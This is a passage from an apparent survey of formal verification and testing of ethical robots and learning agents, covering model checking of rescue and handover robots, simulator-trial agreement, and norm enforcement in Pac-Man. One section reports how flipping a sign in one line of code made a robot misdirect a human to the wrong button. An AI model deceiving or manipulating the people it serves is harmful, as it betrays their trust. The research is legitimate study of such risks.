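In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) set out to verify the engine with AJPF, a model checker for BDI agents and similar programs. AJPF builds on Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine. Wherever the run could continue in more than one way, Java PathFinder tries one continuation, then backtracks and tries each of the others. AJPF adds a language for stating properties of an agent's beliefs and goals. It is attractive because it can examine the program itself instead of a separate model. However, it is slow, and everything it examines, including the agent's surroundings, must be Java code with a finite number of states.

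The Bristol engine was a Python program that controlled a robot in a physical arena. Dennis and colleagues therefore rewrote the engine and replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid, so they did not check the original program.

The new engine uses a list of priorities instead of a weighted sum. It first keeps the actions with the lowest total score for humans, then chooses among those by the score for the robot. In the example above, the first step leaves only "ahead right", so the robot's score is not used. The strict order of priority prevents a large benefit to the robot from outweighing a small harm to a person, which could happen in a weighted sum with the wrong weights.

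The grid had a hole in its central square, and the robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF confirmed that the robot always reached its target. It could not confirm that the humans never fell in, because in some situations the hole lay between the robot and the human, and the robot would have fallen in while trying to reach them.

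Dennis and colleagues then proved a conditional property for each human:

□((danger ∧ path) → □¬fallen)

Once the robot believes that this human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never believe that they have fallen into the hole.

The robot can be in only one place at a time, so if both humans were in danger and it had a safe path to each, it would have to leave one at risk. The property holds because this never happens on the grid. The robot cannot tell that the humans are in danger until they have moved, and by then its own first move has taken it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. When both humans are in danger, the hole always blocks its path to the second. The guarantee of rescue therefore depends partly on the robot being where it cannot reach one of the people. Dennis and colleagues say that the result would have been different if the program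 had chosen at random among the safely reachable squares at the same distance from the hole.

The far-corner move also exposes a weakness in the design. Nobody is in danger when the robot makes the move, but the engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect that the move will leave the robot with no good options later. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' agents could run into conflicts in the same way because they considered only the current state.

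### Why the figures disagree

Dennis and colleagues also exported their model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first human never fell. The second fell with a probability of 0.71875, or 23/32. The results look very different from those of the trials:

| Outcome | Trials (33 runs) | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither human falls | 9% | 28% |
| One falls | 48% | 72% |
| Both fall | 42% | 0% |

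The main reason, according to Dennis and colleagues, is that the grid was much cruder than the arena. On the grid the robot reached any square in a single step, so it could not lose time by changing course halfway. This ruled out the failure that led to the loss of both "lives" in 14 of the 33 trials. The humans on the grid moved or stayed still at random, whereas in the arena they moved steadily towards the hole, and small variations in their timing and direction decided who was saved. The second human was at high risk because the robot tended to go to the far corner, which resulted from the grid's layout.

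The figure of 0.71875 is exact for the grid but no use as a prediction for the arena. A closer model would need smaller squares, shorter time steps and a robot that takes several steps to arrive, all of which would multiply the number of states. The modeller would also have to think of including the half-second cycle, and the evidence that the cycle mattered came from the videos.

### Checking the engine on its own

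Dennis and colleagues then removed the grid altogether. They gave the engine four abstract actions and let each one have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. Each action could therefore have 2⁴ = 16 different sets of outcomes, which makes 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for the four actions. AJPF explored them all and found no exception to these two statements:

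- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole, then it predicts the same for every other action.
- If it selects an action that it predicts will leave the robot in the hole, then every other action would leave a human in the hole, leave the robot in the hole or involve a human in a collision.

These results establish that the engine ranks harms as its designers intended, regardless of where the hole is, what the humans do, or any oddities of the grid.

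They also don't establish whether the predictions are right, just as the theorem about the taxi's beliefs didn't cover its camera. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge, every action scores 0 for her, the engine chooses whichever action is best for the robot, and she falls in. Both statements would also be true if the list of actions never included one that could save her.

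Dennis and Fisher accept this limit deliberately. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), which they wrote with other colleagues, explains why. They prove □B¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening) rather than □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens). A proof of □¬bad depends on a model of the world and any assumptions hidden in it, whereas a proof of □B¬bad needs only a list of the inputs the agent could receive, which the model checker tries in every combination. The result is also useful when a program replaces a human pilot, because a regulator may want to know whether the program would make the same decisions as the pilot, given the same information.

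The value of the proof then depends on the quality of the information. Simulation can reasonably be used to predict a collision or a fall, but Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, doubt that simulation can reveal a threat to someone's freedom of choice or to privacy within a family. An engine weighing such harms would need other sources of evidence, which they consider little explored.

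### Breaking a principle only when the alternatives are worse

The same approach can handle exceptions, which the taxi's speed rule could not. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes ETHAN, a BDI agent for pilotless aircraft in emergencies where a planning program has to devise new plans. The planner labels each candidate plan with the principles it would violate, including the Rules of the Air, and ETHAN chooses the least bad plan according to an ethical policy that ranks the principles. Using AJPF, the researchers verified that ETHAN only selects a plan that violates a principle if all the other available plans are worse.

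One of their test cases was an emergency landing. The policy ranked harm to people as the worst violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. There were four possible landing sites:

1. A field with overhead power lines, which risked damage to property.
2. A field with people in it, which risked harm to them.
3. An empty public road, which risked damage to property.
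4. An empty field, which violated nothing.

AJPF checked the agent's choice for every combination of available sites. Four sites give only 15 combinations with at least one site available, so a person could also check them by hand. The aircraft landed on the road only if the empty field was unavailable, as its designers wanted. The policy has no preference between the road and the power lines, because both have the same label. Someone who thought cutting off a hospital's electricity was worse than cracking the road surface would have to add another principle.

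ETHAN's property allows breaking a rule for a good reason but not for a bad one. However, it relies on the planner's labels, just as the rescue robot relies on its simulator.

### Tying the proof closer to the robot

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, concluded from the 2015 mismatch that it is hard to extract an accurate model from a Python program when the ethical reasoning is tightly integrated with the rest of the code. For the next version of the rescue robot, they wrote a Python library for BDI agents and used it to put the ethical reasoning in a separate module. A second program automatically translated that module into a form that AJPF could check. AJPF was still checking a translation, so for full assurance they recommend a model checker that works directly on Python.

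Bremner and colleagues wanted the robot to be proactive as well as verifiable. A filter that only vetoes actions will never rescue anyone, because the ordinary controller would not propose a rescue. In their design, the controller proposes tasks, such as walking to one of two objects. If every proposed task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human on their predicted path. The researchers also wanted the robot to be transparent, so it logs its beliefs and the rules it applies for people to inspect later.

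The robot compares tasks by Asimov's three laws in order. It prefers the task that keeps the human further from danger. If tasks are equal on that measure, it prefers the one that better carries out a human's order, and then the one that keeps the robot itself further from danger. Distances that meet a threshold count as equally good, so that small changes in sensor readings do not keep changing the decision. Setting the thresholds is partly an ethical choice. For example, a high threshold for danger to the robot would make it more inclined to protect itself.

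Bremner and colleagues tested the design with two NAO humanoid robots, one of which played the human. They report one demonstration run for each of five experiments and describe each as representative of several runs. The robot avoided a dangerous object when it had no orders but walked to it when ordered. It intercepted the human on the way to danger even when ordered to go elsewhere, and carried out the order afterwards. It predicted walking times inaccurately, so it met the human from the side instead of in front, but it replanned about once a second and still arrived in time. In the fifth experiment, an extra rule favoured interception points where the robot would have longer to wait. The robot then met the human squarely on the path, but closer to the danger.

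The robot behaved as intended in all five experiments. But it was twice as fast as the "human", and there was only one human to save. The experiments did not repeat the dilemma in which the robot's predecessor had failed.

For the verification, AJPF tried every possible result of comparing the tasks. With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each of the three laws took less than a minute to check. With three tasks, there were so many combinations that Bremner and colleagues stopped the search after a week.

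The properties for the three laws all take the form "if the robot selects this task, then no other task was better in a way that should have counted". A robot that never selects a task satisfies them all. Bremner and colleagues therefore ran another check with three tasks, to prove that the robot eventually selects one, and AJPF quickly found a counterexample. The combinations it was trying included some in which task 1 was better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task was then the best, so the robot selected none.

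Distances in the real world cannot form such a circle. Bremner and colleagues added the assumption that the comparisons are always consistent, and argued for it informally in their supplementary material. This reduced the model to 1,708,076 states, and AJPF proved every property, in about three days each.

The search covered three tasks, which Bremner and colleagues consider sufficient because the planner adds three. During a rescue, however, the robot chose among five: the two objects and the three interception points. A short argument by hand covers the difference. If the comparisons never form a circle and never end in a tie, any finite list of tasks has exactly one that beats all the others. The week-long search tried to establish this by brute force, but it also tested the program's own logic, which the argument does not test.

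### One changed line

A proof about a decision module applies only while the module stays unchanged. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) investigated how large a change would turn a helpful robot into a harmful one. They had two NAO robots play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot played the human, who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which earned a reward. The other robot had this information. It could do nothing, go to either button itself or point at either button, and it predicted the outcome of each action for both players.

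The original robot pointed to the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that calculated how desirable an outcome was. One change made the robot go to the correct button itself and sometimes block the human's way. Another, which only added a minus sign, made it direct the human to the wrong button, although it gained nothing by doing so.

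They fear that a dishonest manufacturer, a careless user or a hacker could make such a change, and suggest encrypting the rules or having the robot confirm them with a secure server. They do not expect these measures to stop a determined attacker, and they seriously doubt that it is wise to build ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots.

The experiment supports only part of this argument, because it shows that the change is easy for someone who can already edit the code, but not how hard it would be to gain that access. Vanderelst and Winfield admit that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics. They argue that those robots would be harder to turn into weapons, because an ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules, but they did not test this. Having so few rules also makes tampering easier to detect. If someone reversed the scores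 in the consequence engine that Dennis and colleagues verified, the engine would choose to let a human fall when a safe action was available, and repeating the 65,536-case check would reveal this. But someone would have to run the check on the code installed in the robot and repeat it after every update.

### Who decides what the robot should do

All these proofs check a program against an ethical ranking that somebody chose. One way to choose it is to have the people affected approve an explicit list of rules. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), Dennis and Fisher use a mistake from their own work to show that approval is not enough.

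A smart home was designed to get people out if there was a fire. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the principle forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. At night, people need the lights on to find their way out. Turning on the lights and evacuating had a total value of +9, but the principle forbade it because the bad consequence (lights on) was the means to the good one (people safe). As a result, the house did not evacuate anyone.

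Each entry in the list looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. Even specialists can easily make this mistake. Dennis and Fisher do not mention that, in the simplified version they publish, the plan also breaks the principle's condition that no intended consequence may be bad, because the list describes having the lights on as intended. The designers could not agree on a remedy at first, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on.

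They conclude that verifiers need to prove two kinds of property. The first is that the program follows its ethical theory correctly, as in the check of Asimov's laws. The smart home could pass every check of this kind and still fail to evacuate people from a fire. The second is that the program does the right thing in specific scenarios where people agree on the answer, such as evacuating a burning house by day or night, or landing in an empty field.

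Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, apply a similar division to a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot must choose between accepting her decision, trying again later and trying again immediately. Its rules use degrees of truth, so a condition can be severe to degree 0.9. Dyoub and Lisi checked the structure of the rules and found no gaps, contradictions, circular reasoning or redundancy. They then compared the rules with a reference model that they had discussed with experts in the field. The rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, and one rule was absent. After they added both, the robot's support for "try again later" in one test case was 0.64. The reference required more than 0.7, so the rules failed again, though they would have passed if the expert had set the minimum at 0.6.

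## One handover task checked by proof, simulation and trials

The rescue robot researchers explained why their grid model and arena trials gave very different failure rates, but they did not remove the difference. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, made removing such differences part of their method. They checked a short handover task with a probabilistic model, a simulator and a physical robot. When two results disagreed, they looked for the reason and corrected the model or the simulator, until all three gave a success rate of about 88%. They argue that this process, which they call corroboration, justifies more confidence than any one method could.

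### The task and the three methods

BERT 2 is an upper-body humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. It helps a person to assemble a table, and the study covers the handover of a table leg. When the person signals it to start, the robot picks up the leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. After the person answers, the robot checks whether the person is looking at the leg (gaze), is pulling on it (pressure) and has a hand on it (location). It lets go if all three conditions hold within a time limit, and otherwise keeps its grip.

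Webster and colleagues wrote eight rules for this task. The first sets a minimum success rate, for which they considered 95% in a hypothetical factory and 60% in a research laboratory. The others draw on international safety standards for robots. For example, the robot must not release the leg to a person who is not ready, and its hand must move slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person.

The three methods trade realism against coverage. A model checker examines every run of a model, but the model has to be crude. A simulator can include friction, weight and the robot's real control code, but it only samples the possible runs. Trials use the real robot and real people, but only a few can be run. For the handover task, the model checker took about 40 seconds to build the final model and 0.05 seconds to calculate the success rate. Each simulated handover took 69 seconds, so running 500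 one after another would take nearly ten hours. The trials needed ten volunteers, an ethics committee's approval and an operator who pressed a key whenever a volunteer spoke to the robot.

### A model in which errors did not matter

The model checker was PRISM, which Dennis and colleagues had also used for the rescue robot. In a probabilistic model, each step from one state to another has a probability. The chance of reaching a goal from a given state is the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by the probability of stepping to each. This gives one equation per state, and PRISM solves the equations together.

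A single state is enough to show what happened with BERT 2. Suppose the robot is waiting, and each time it reads its sensors there is a chance q that all three are right. If they are not, it reads them again. Its chance p of eventually handing over the leg satisfies

p = q + (1 − q)p

and the only solution is p = 1, however poor the sensors are, as long as q is above zero. If the robot gives up after k readings, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Webster and colleagues had no measurements yet, so they guessed that each sensor was right 95% of the time, which makes q about 0.86. Six wrong readings in a row would then occur about once in 120,000 handovers.

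Their model was more detailed, with 42,960 states and a time-out after 100 seconds, but it worked the same way. The modelled person always looked, pulled and held correctly, and the robot never dropped anything. A handover could fail only if the sensors kept making errors until the time-out. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995%, which met both thresholds.

The simulation results were different. In early runs, the researchers saw the leg sometimes fall out of the robot's hand, which they had not considered. Their automatic check would have missed this because it started only after the sensors indicated that the person was ready. They rewrote the check to start when the robot grasped the leg, and the robot then succeeded in 80 of 100 simulated handovers.

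### Ten volunteers and a hundred handovers

Before the volunteers took part, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg 3 times, so the model's drop rate of zero was too low and the simulator's rate of 20% was much too high. Each of the ten volunteers then practised until they had succeeded three times in a row. After that, each attempted ten handovers, which they were told to try to complete successfully.

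In the trials, 88 of 100 handovers succeeded. The robot dropped the leg in 2, did not detect the volunteer's pull in 7, and lost track of where the volunteer's hand was in relation to the leg in 3. The first simulation's success rate was within eight percentage points of the real one, but largely by accident. All its failures were dropped legs, which accounted for only 2 of the 12 real failures, and it did not reproduce the sensing errors that caused the other 10.

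Webster and colleagues next tuned the simulator to match the trials. They replaced default values for weights, materials and the limits of the robot's joints, and made the simulated tracking system misplace the leg in 3.1% of readings. They also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error, until missed pulls were about as common as in the trials. After tuning, 439 of 500 simulated runs (87.8%) succeeded.

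The researchers also put the measured error rates into the PRISM model, and the result was still 99.9995%. The trials had measured how often a sensor error spoiled a whole handover, but the model applied those rates to each reading and let the robot try again. It wrongly treated repeated readings as independent, so it missed errors that last for several readings. The researchers traced all seven missed pulls to volunteers who pulled more gently than usual, and someone who pulls gently probably keeps doing so for the next few readings.

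They corrected the model one step at a time, much as Winikoff had changed one thing per comparison with the cleaning robot:

| Version of the PRISM model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor errors, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor errors, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor errors, one reading per handover | 90.0% |
| Dropped legs added | 88.2% |
| Software crash added | 88.0% |

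The final model's use of one reading per handover is also an approximation. The tracking system lost the leg only briefly, so a second reading might have allowed some of those handovers to succeed. Webster and colleagues recommend making the sensing less sensitive to momentary errors, but their final model cannot be used to predict how much that would help because they had removed repeated readings from it.

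### What only one method could find

The software crash in the last row of the table occurred in one of the tuned simulator's 500 runs, when the control program could not connect to its motion planner in time and had no instructions for handling that. The PRISM model could not have revealed this, since the researchers had written it by hand and had not thought of the possibility. The trials were too few to be likely to reveal it, because a fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has only an 18% chance of appearing in a hundred. The crash may never happen on the real robot, because the simulator may have overloaded the computer, but Webster and colleagues included it as a precaution.

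Their results for six of the other rules show how unevenly the methods covered them:

| Rule | Trials | Tuned simulation | PRISM model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not release the leg to an unready person | Never arose | 53 of 53 | Probability 1 |
| Release it to a ready person | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 0.880 |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 0.998 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not expressible |
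| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not expressible |
| Keep the hand below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | Never arose | Not expressible |

The model did not include distances or speeds, so PRISM could not check the last three rules. Including them was possible in principle but would have greatly increased the number of states. The simulated person never came within 10 cm of the robot, so the trials provide the only evidence about hand speed when a person is that close. That evidence relies on the robot's own sensors, and Webster and colleagues say that a real safety assessment should use independent ones.

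The robot started too fast in 20 of 98 trials. (The study's text gives 78, which is apparently the number of passes.) This is arguably the most worrying result for safety, and the researchers recommend limiting the robot's speed when it resets.

The three results for releasing the leg to a ready person differ because each method tested a different version of the rule. In the trials, "ready" meant the volunteer was visibly ready. In the simulation, it meant the sensors reported readiness, so a sensor error could not count as a violation. In the PRISM model, "ready" again referred to the person, but dropped legs and crashes also counted as failures.

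Neither the simulation nor the proof properly tested the rule about unready people, although its perfect score in one and success in the other make it look the best supported. The simulated person was ready in all 500 runs, so the 53 cases must have been ones where a sensor wrongly reported that the person was not ready and the robot correctly obeyed the sensor. In the PRISM model, too, the person was always ready when the robot checked. The researchers also set the rate of false positives, where a sensor reports that an unready person is ready, to zero because the trials had produced none. But the trials could not have produced any, because no volunteer was ever unready.

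The original model set false positives at 5% of readings, a rate that makes repeated readings dangerous. Suppose a person has a hand on the leg and is pulling, but has looked away. On each reading there is about a 4.5% chance that the gaze sensor errs while the other two are right, and after 15 readings there is an even chance that the robot has let go. Retries would therefore make the robot unreliable with a distracted person, even though they made it almost infallible with an attentive one. To find the true rate, the researchers would have had to ask some volunteers to look away or let go.

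*Formalizing and Guaranteeing\* Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) calls verifying a complete human-robot system unrealistic and concludes that a formal model needs explicit assumptions about the person. Webster and colleagues explicitly describe the person in their model as completely reliable, and limit their 88% to a "typical use case" in which someone familiar with the robot is trying to succeed. That condition is easy to forget when reading that PRISM proved the safety rule with probability 1.

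### Why the three figures agree

Webster and colleagues report the average of their final results as 87.9% ± 0.1%. The small margin reflects how the researchers obtained the figures. PRISM's final answer is the product of four numbers that they had put into the model:

0.998 × 0.98 × 91/98 × 95/98 = 0.8804

These are the chances of no crash, no dropped leg, no missed pull and no misplaced hand. The last three come from the trials, so the model's result was bound to be close to 88%. It differs slightly from the trial result for two reasons, which nearly cancel out. The model allows both sensing errors to occur in the same handover, which never happened in the trials and raises the success rate by 0.2 points. It also includes the possibility of a crash, which never happened in the trials either and lowers the rate by almost the same amount. The simulator's 87.8% is not independent of the trials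 either, because the researchers tuned the simulator until its failures were about as common as the real ones.

Fitting models to data is normal, and here it showed that the known kinds of failure were enough to account for the total. But the final agreement between the three figures does not independently confirm the trial results. If the volunteers had been unusually skilful, all three figures would have been too high. The researchers learned more from the earlier disagreements, which exposed the omission of dropped legs, the simulator's poor physics and the mistaken treatment of sensor errors.

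The uncertainty in the 88% comes mainly from the number of trials. For a success rate p̂ in n independent trials, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for the true rate, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 88 successes in 100 trials, this gives a range of 80% to 93%, so the robot clearly meets the 60% threshold and appears to miss the 95% one.

However, the hundred handovers came from only ten people. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that robot trials may be correlated if they share a set-up or an operator, and the same applies to trials that share a volunteer. Four volunteers succeeded every time, while two others accounted for 7 of the 12 failures. If everyone had had the same chance of success, scores this uneven would have come up only about one time in twenty. Webster and colleagues found no significant effect of robotics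 experience or practice during the trials, but this does not rule out differences between individuals. Treating the volunteers' ten scores as ten observations gives an interval of roughly 78% to 98%. Keeping the Wilson formula but reducing the number of trials to reflect the uneven scores gives 77% to 94%. Neither calculation is precise with so few people, and the robot's failure to reach 95% is less certain than it first appears.

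Eight of the ten volunteers had a background in robotics. They succeeded in 72 of 80 handovers, and the other two volunteers succeeded in 16 of 20. Both dropped legs happened to occur with these two newcomers, and excluding those two handovers, the success rates are almost the same, at 90% and 89%. This is mildly reassuring, but two newcomers who practised until they succeeded are a poor guide to how an untrained, tired or impatient worker would do.

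Webster and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that ten volunteers were enough to demonstrate the method, but that a real assessment would need a larger and more varied group. They also say that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate, that agreement on one rule does not establish agreement on others, and that confidence intervals do not measure a model's accuracy.

Their advice for when the methods cannot be made to agree is less convincing. If three methods estimate reliability at 92%, 98% and 93%, they suggest concluding that the system is at least 92% reliable. But all three estimates could be too high, for example because every method left out the same kind of failure. In their own study, no method included a person who was not ready.

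*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes the BERT 2 study among 11 cases discussed at a research workshop. The open problem it lists for the study is how to extend the approach beyond narrowly defined tasks.

### Testing a model on data it has not seen

An independent check would compare the model's prediction with trials that were not used to build it. The published scores allow a small version of this check. The failure rates of the first five volunteers predict a success rate of 86%, and the other five succeeded in 45 of 50 handovers, or 90%. The difference is well within chance, but the agreement mostly shows that the two groups were alike, since the model does little more than multiply rates. A harder test would be to change the robot, perhaps by making it respond to a lighter pull, use the simulator to predict the new success rate,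 and then run new trials.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends keeping development tasks and test tasks apart, and treating simulation as "a screen rather than a verdict". Few studies that combine formal models with physical robots do this, but *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), a successor to the BERT 2 study and also from Bristol, comes close. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues studied five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom and must never enter a zone in front of the fire exit. They built PRISM models from two simulators, then ran five trials with physical robots, which they did not use to build the models. An external camera system, rather than the robots' own sensors, measured their positions.

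The models, the simulators and the trials all showed the robots breaking the rule. The amounts were much further apart:

| Average time in a 200-second run | Detailed simulator | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the surrounding buffer | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |

The agreement about the violation is evidence for the models, since nobody had fitted them to the physical robots, but it was an easy test. The robots wandered at random, and the researchers only afterwards proposed a way to steer them away from the exit, so even a rough model was likely to show some of them entering the zone. The times were a harder test, and the simulator underestimated the problem by a factor of 1.6 to 4. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute this to the random movement and to small inaccuracies that add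 up over a run. They consider it too expensive to run enough physical trials to settle the matter.

Engineers can also test a model against new data when they use it to design a controller. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reports a shift towards this use, citing underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks. In a real-world trial, plans produced with a model checker did better than existing plans designed by hand. A badly wrong model would be unlikely to produce better plans, although a plan can outperform others even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate.

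Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use real trials to correct the simulator's result instead of tuning the simulator until it matches. They run each real trial a second time in simulation, with the same object in the same position, and then run many more simulations without a real counterpart. Their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

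If simulated handovers succeeded 80% of the time and the paired real handovers did 8 percentage points better than their simulated counterparts, the estimate would be 88%. A poor simulator would make the interval wider, but the interval would still be valid if the real trials were a random sample of the conditions of interest. Its width depends on whether the simulator fails in the same handovers as the robot. The tuned BERT 2 simulator failed about as often as the real robot, but nobody checked whether it failed in the same handovers, so its 500 runs do not narrow the interval.

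Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that moved toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% interval for one control program's average score shrank from 19 points to 16. Across two control programs, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by between a fifth and a quarter. In another set-up, the real and simulated scores were unrelated, and simulation did not help. To check how often their intervals contained the true value, the researchers used one simulator in place of the physical robot.

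In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address uncertainty in the model itself. They give the model checker, PRISM, a range for each measured error rate instead of a single value, and it calculates the worst result for any combination of rates within those ranges. They then collect data in new conditions and estimate the probability that the error rates there still fall within the ranges.

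They tried this on two simulated systems, one of which was an agent steering towards a target. When conditions had not changed, their estimates of that likelihood were between 65% and 78%. In ten sets of altered conditions, where the agent reached its target between 2.5% and about 50% of the time, the estimate was always zero. The drawback is that the guarantee is cautious. In the original conditions, the agent succeeded in every run, but the success rate guaranteed using PRISM was only 58%. They also did not test small changes in conditions, because they could not tell whether the model should still apply.

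The same approach can be applied by hand to BERT 2. With 95% ranges for dropped legs, missed pulls and misplaced hands, the success rate could be from 73% to 96%, even without the crash. This range is wider than the interval from the trials because it allows all three rates to be at their worst, or their best, at once. There were no observations for estimating the false-positive rate, so its range is 0% to 100%. If the model also included an unready person, PRISM could not guarantee that the robot would keep hold of the leg.

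## Learning agents under norms in Pac-Man and taxi worlds

People wrote the decision rules for the robots described so far, but a reinforcement learning agent learns its own by trial and error, from rewards and penalties. Much of the research on norms for such agents uses small computer games, where a thousand trials are easy to run. These games have provided unusually good failure counts and have also revealed ways an agent can follow the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose.

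### Why a learned policy is hard to verify

A common method, Q-learning, gives each action a in each state s a number Q(s, a). It estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. After every action the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is −1 and the best estimate in the new state is 20. With γ = 0.9, the reward plus the discounted best estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. With α = 0.5, the old estimate moves halfway to 17, becoming 13.5. The trained agent's policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

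Such a policy contains numbers but no rules that a verifier could compare with a norm. A model checker could in principle follow the policy through every state, but there may be far too many states. In the arcade game Pac-Man, a player moves through a maze eating pellets while ghosts wander about. A maze with 97 pellets has 2⁹⁷ combinations of eaten and uneaten pellets, about 1.6 × 10²⁹, not counting the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. An agent cannot store a value for every state, so it estimates Q from a few features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet. A small change in one feature's weight can therefore alter its behaviour throughout the maze.

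### A theorem prover that vetoes moves

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) checks a learned policy's moves one at a time without changing the policy. In the game, ghosts normally eat Pac-Man, but when Pac-Man eats a power pellet they become temporarily "scared", and each ghost Pac-Man then eats is worth 200 points. The vegan norm forbids Pac-Man from ever eating a ghost, even though the game rewards it.

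A program called the normative supervisor takes these steps before each move:

1. It turns the state of the game into logical facts, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whether each ghost is scared.
2. It adds the norms as rules. One forbids eating ghosts. Counts-as rules connect this to the controls: if a scared ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it. Pac-Man cannot know where the ghost will go next, so any move that might end in eating it counts.
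3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves the rules forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent takes whichever remaining move has the highest Q.

The rules are written in a defeasible logic, in which a conclusion stands unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. A permission to eat orange ghosts can override the general ban without the ban being rewritten. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and there were rarely more than 50 rules. Checking actions in this way while an agent runs is called runtime enforcement, and developers also use it for language-model agents.

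Neufeld proves that the rules do not forbid any move that the supervisor leaves the agent in step 4. The theorem covers one action in one state and takes the facts and rules as given. If the translation omits a ghost, a forbidden move will pass, because the supervisor allows whatever it cannot prove forbidden. The theorem also does not cover where a series of permitted moves may lead.

"Provable" has the same narrow meaning in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), where the supervisor penalizes moves during training instead of blocking them. The prover determines whether a move should be penalized, but experiments are needed to show whether the agent learns to avoid such moves.

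The supervisor has two versions. The faster one checks whether the rules forbid an action, but it cannot handle every set of norms. Suppose a robot must greet visitors, and either waving or speaking counts as a greeting. One rule turns the duty to greet into a duty to wave, and another turns it into a duty to speak. The robot can do only one thing at a time, so each duty forbids the other action. The slower version avoids this problem by treating waving as done and checking whether any duty remains unfulfilled. But it has to run the prover once for every available action, and Neufeld used the faster version for Pac-Man.

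### A thousand games in each maze

Neufeld compared blocking with punishment in two mazes. The small maze was a 5 by 3 grid with one ghost and 11 food pellets, and each agent trained in it for 9,000 games. The large maze had two ghosts, and each agent trained in it for 300 games. The ghosts moved at random, and every test consisted of 1,000 games.

| Treatment of the norm | Small maze: games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten | Large maze: games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
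|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 442 | 851 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Blocking during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 434 | 142 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 1 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

The 3/n rule suits these tests better than most robot trials because the game generates the situations at random. The agent with blocking ate no ghosts in 1,000 games in the small maze, so the rule implies that it breaks the norm in at most about 0.3% of such games. However, each row appears to describe a single trained agent, and retraining could produce a different policy.

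Blocking alone ruined the agent's play in the small maze because the agent had planned without taking the norm into account. Neufeld compares the agent to a driverless car that learns a road is private only when it gets there, and then has to turn back. An agent trained with penalties can plan a different route from the start.

Neufeld concludes that penalties work better than blocking in the large maze, but the difference, 34 ghosts eaten against 43, could easily be chance. The evidence for combining the two is stronger, since a difference of 21 against 43 is unlikely to be chance. In 2019, Noothigattu and others trained a Pac-Man agent to follow the vegan norm from demonstrations and counted 0.03 ghosts eaten per game over 100 games. That is about three ghosts, too few to rank their method against these methods.

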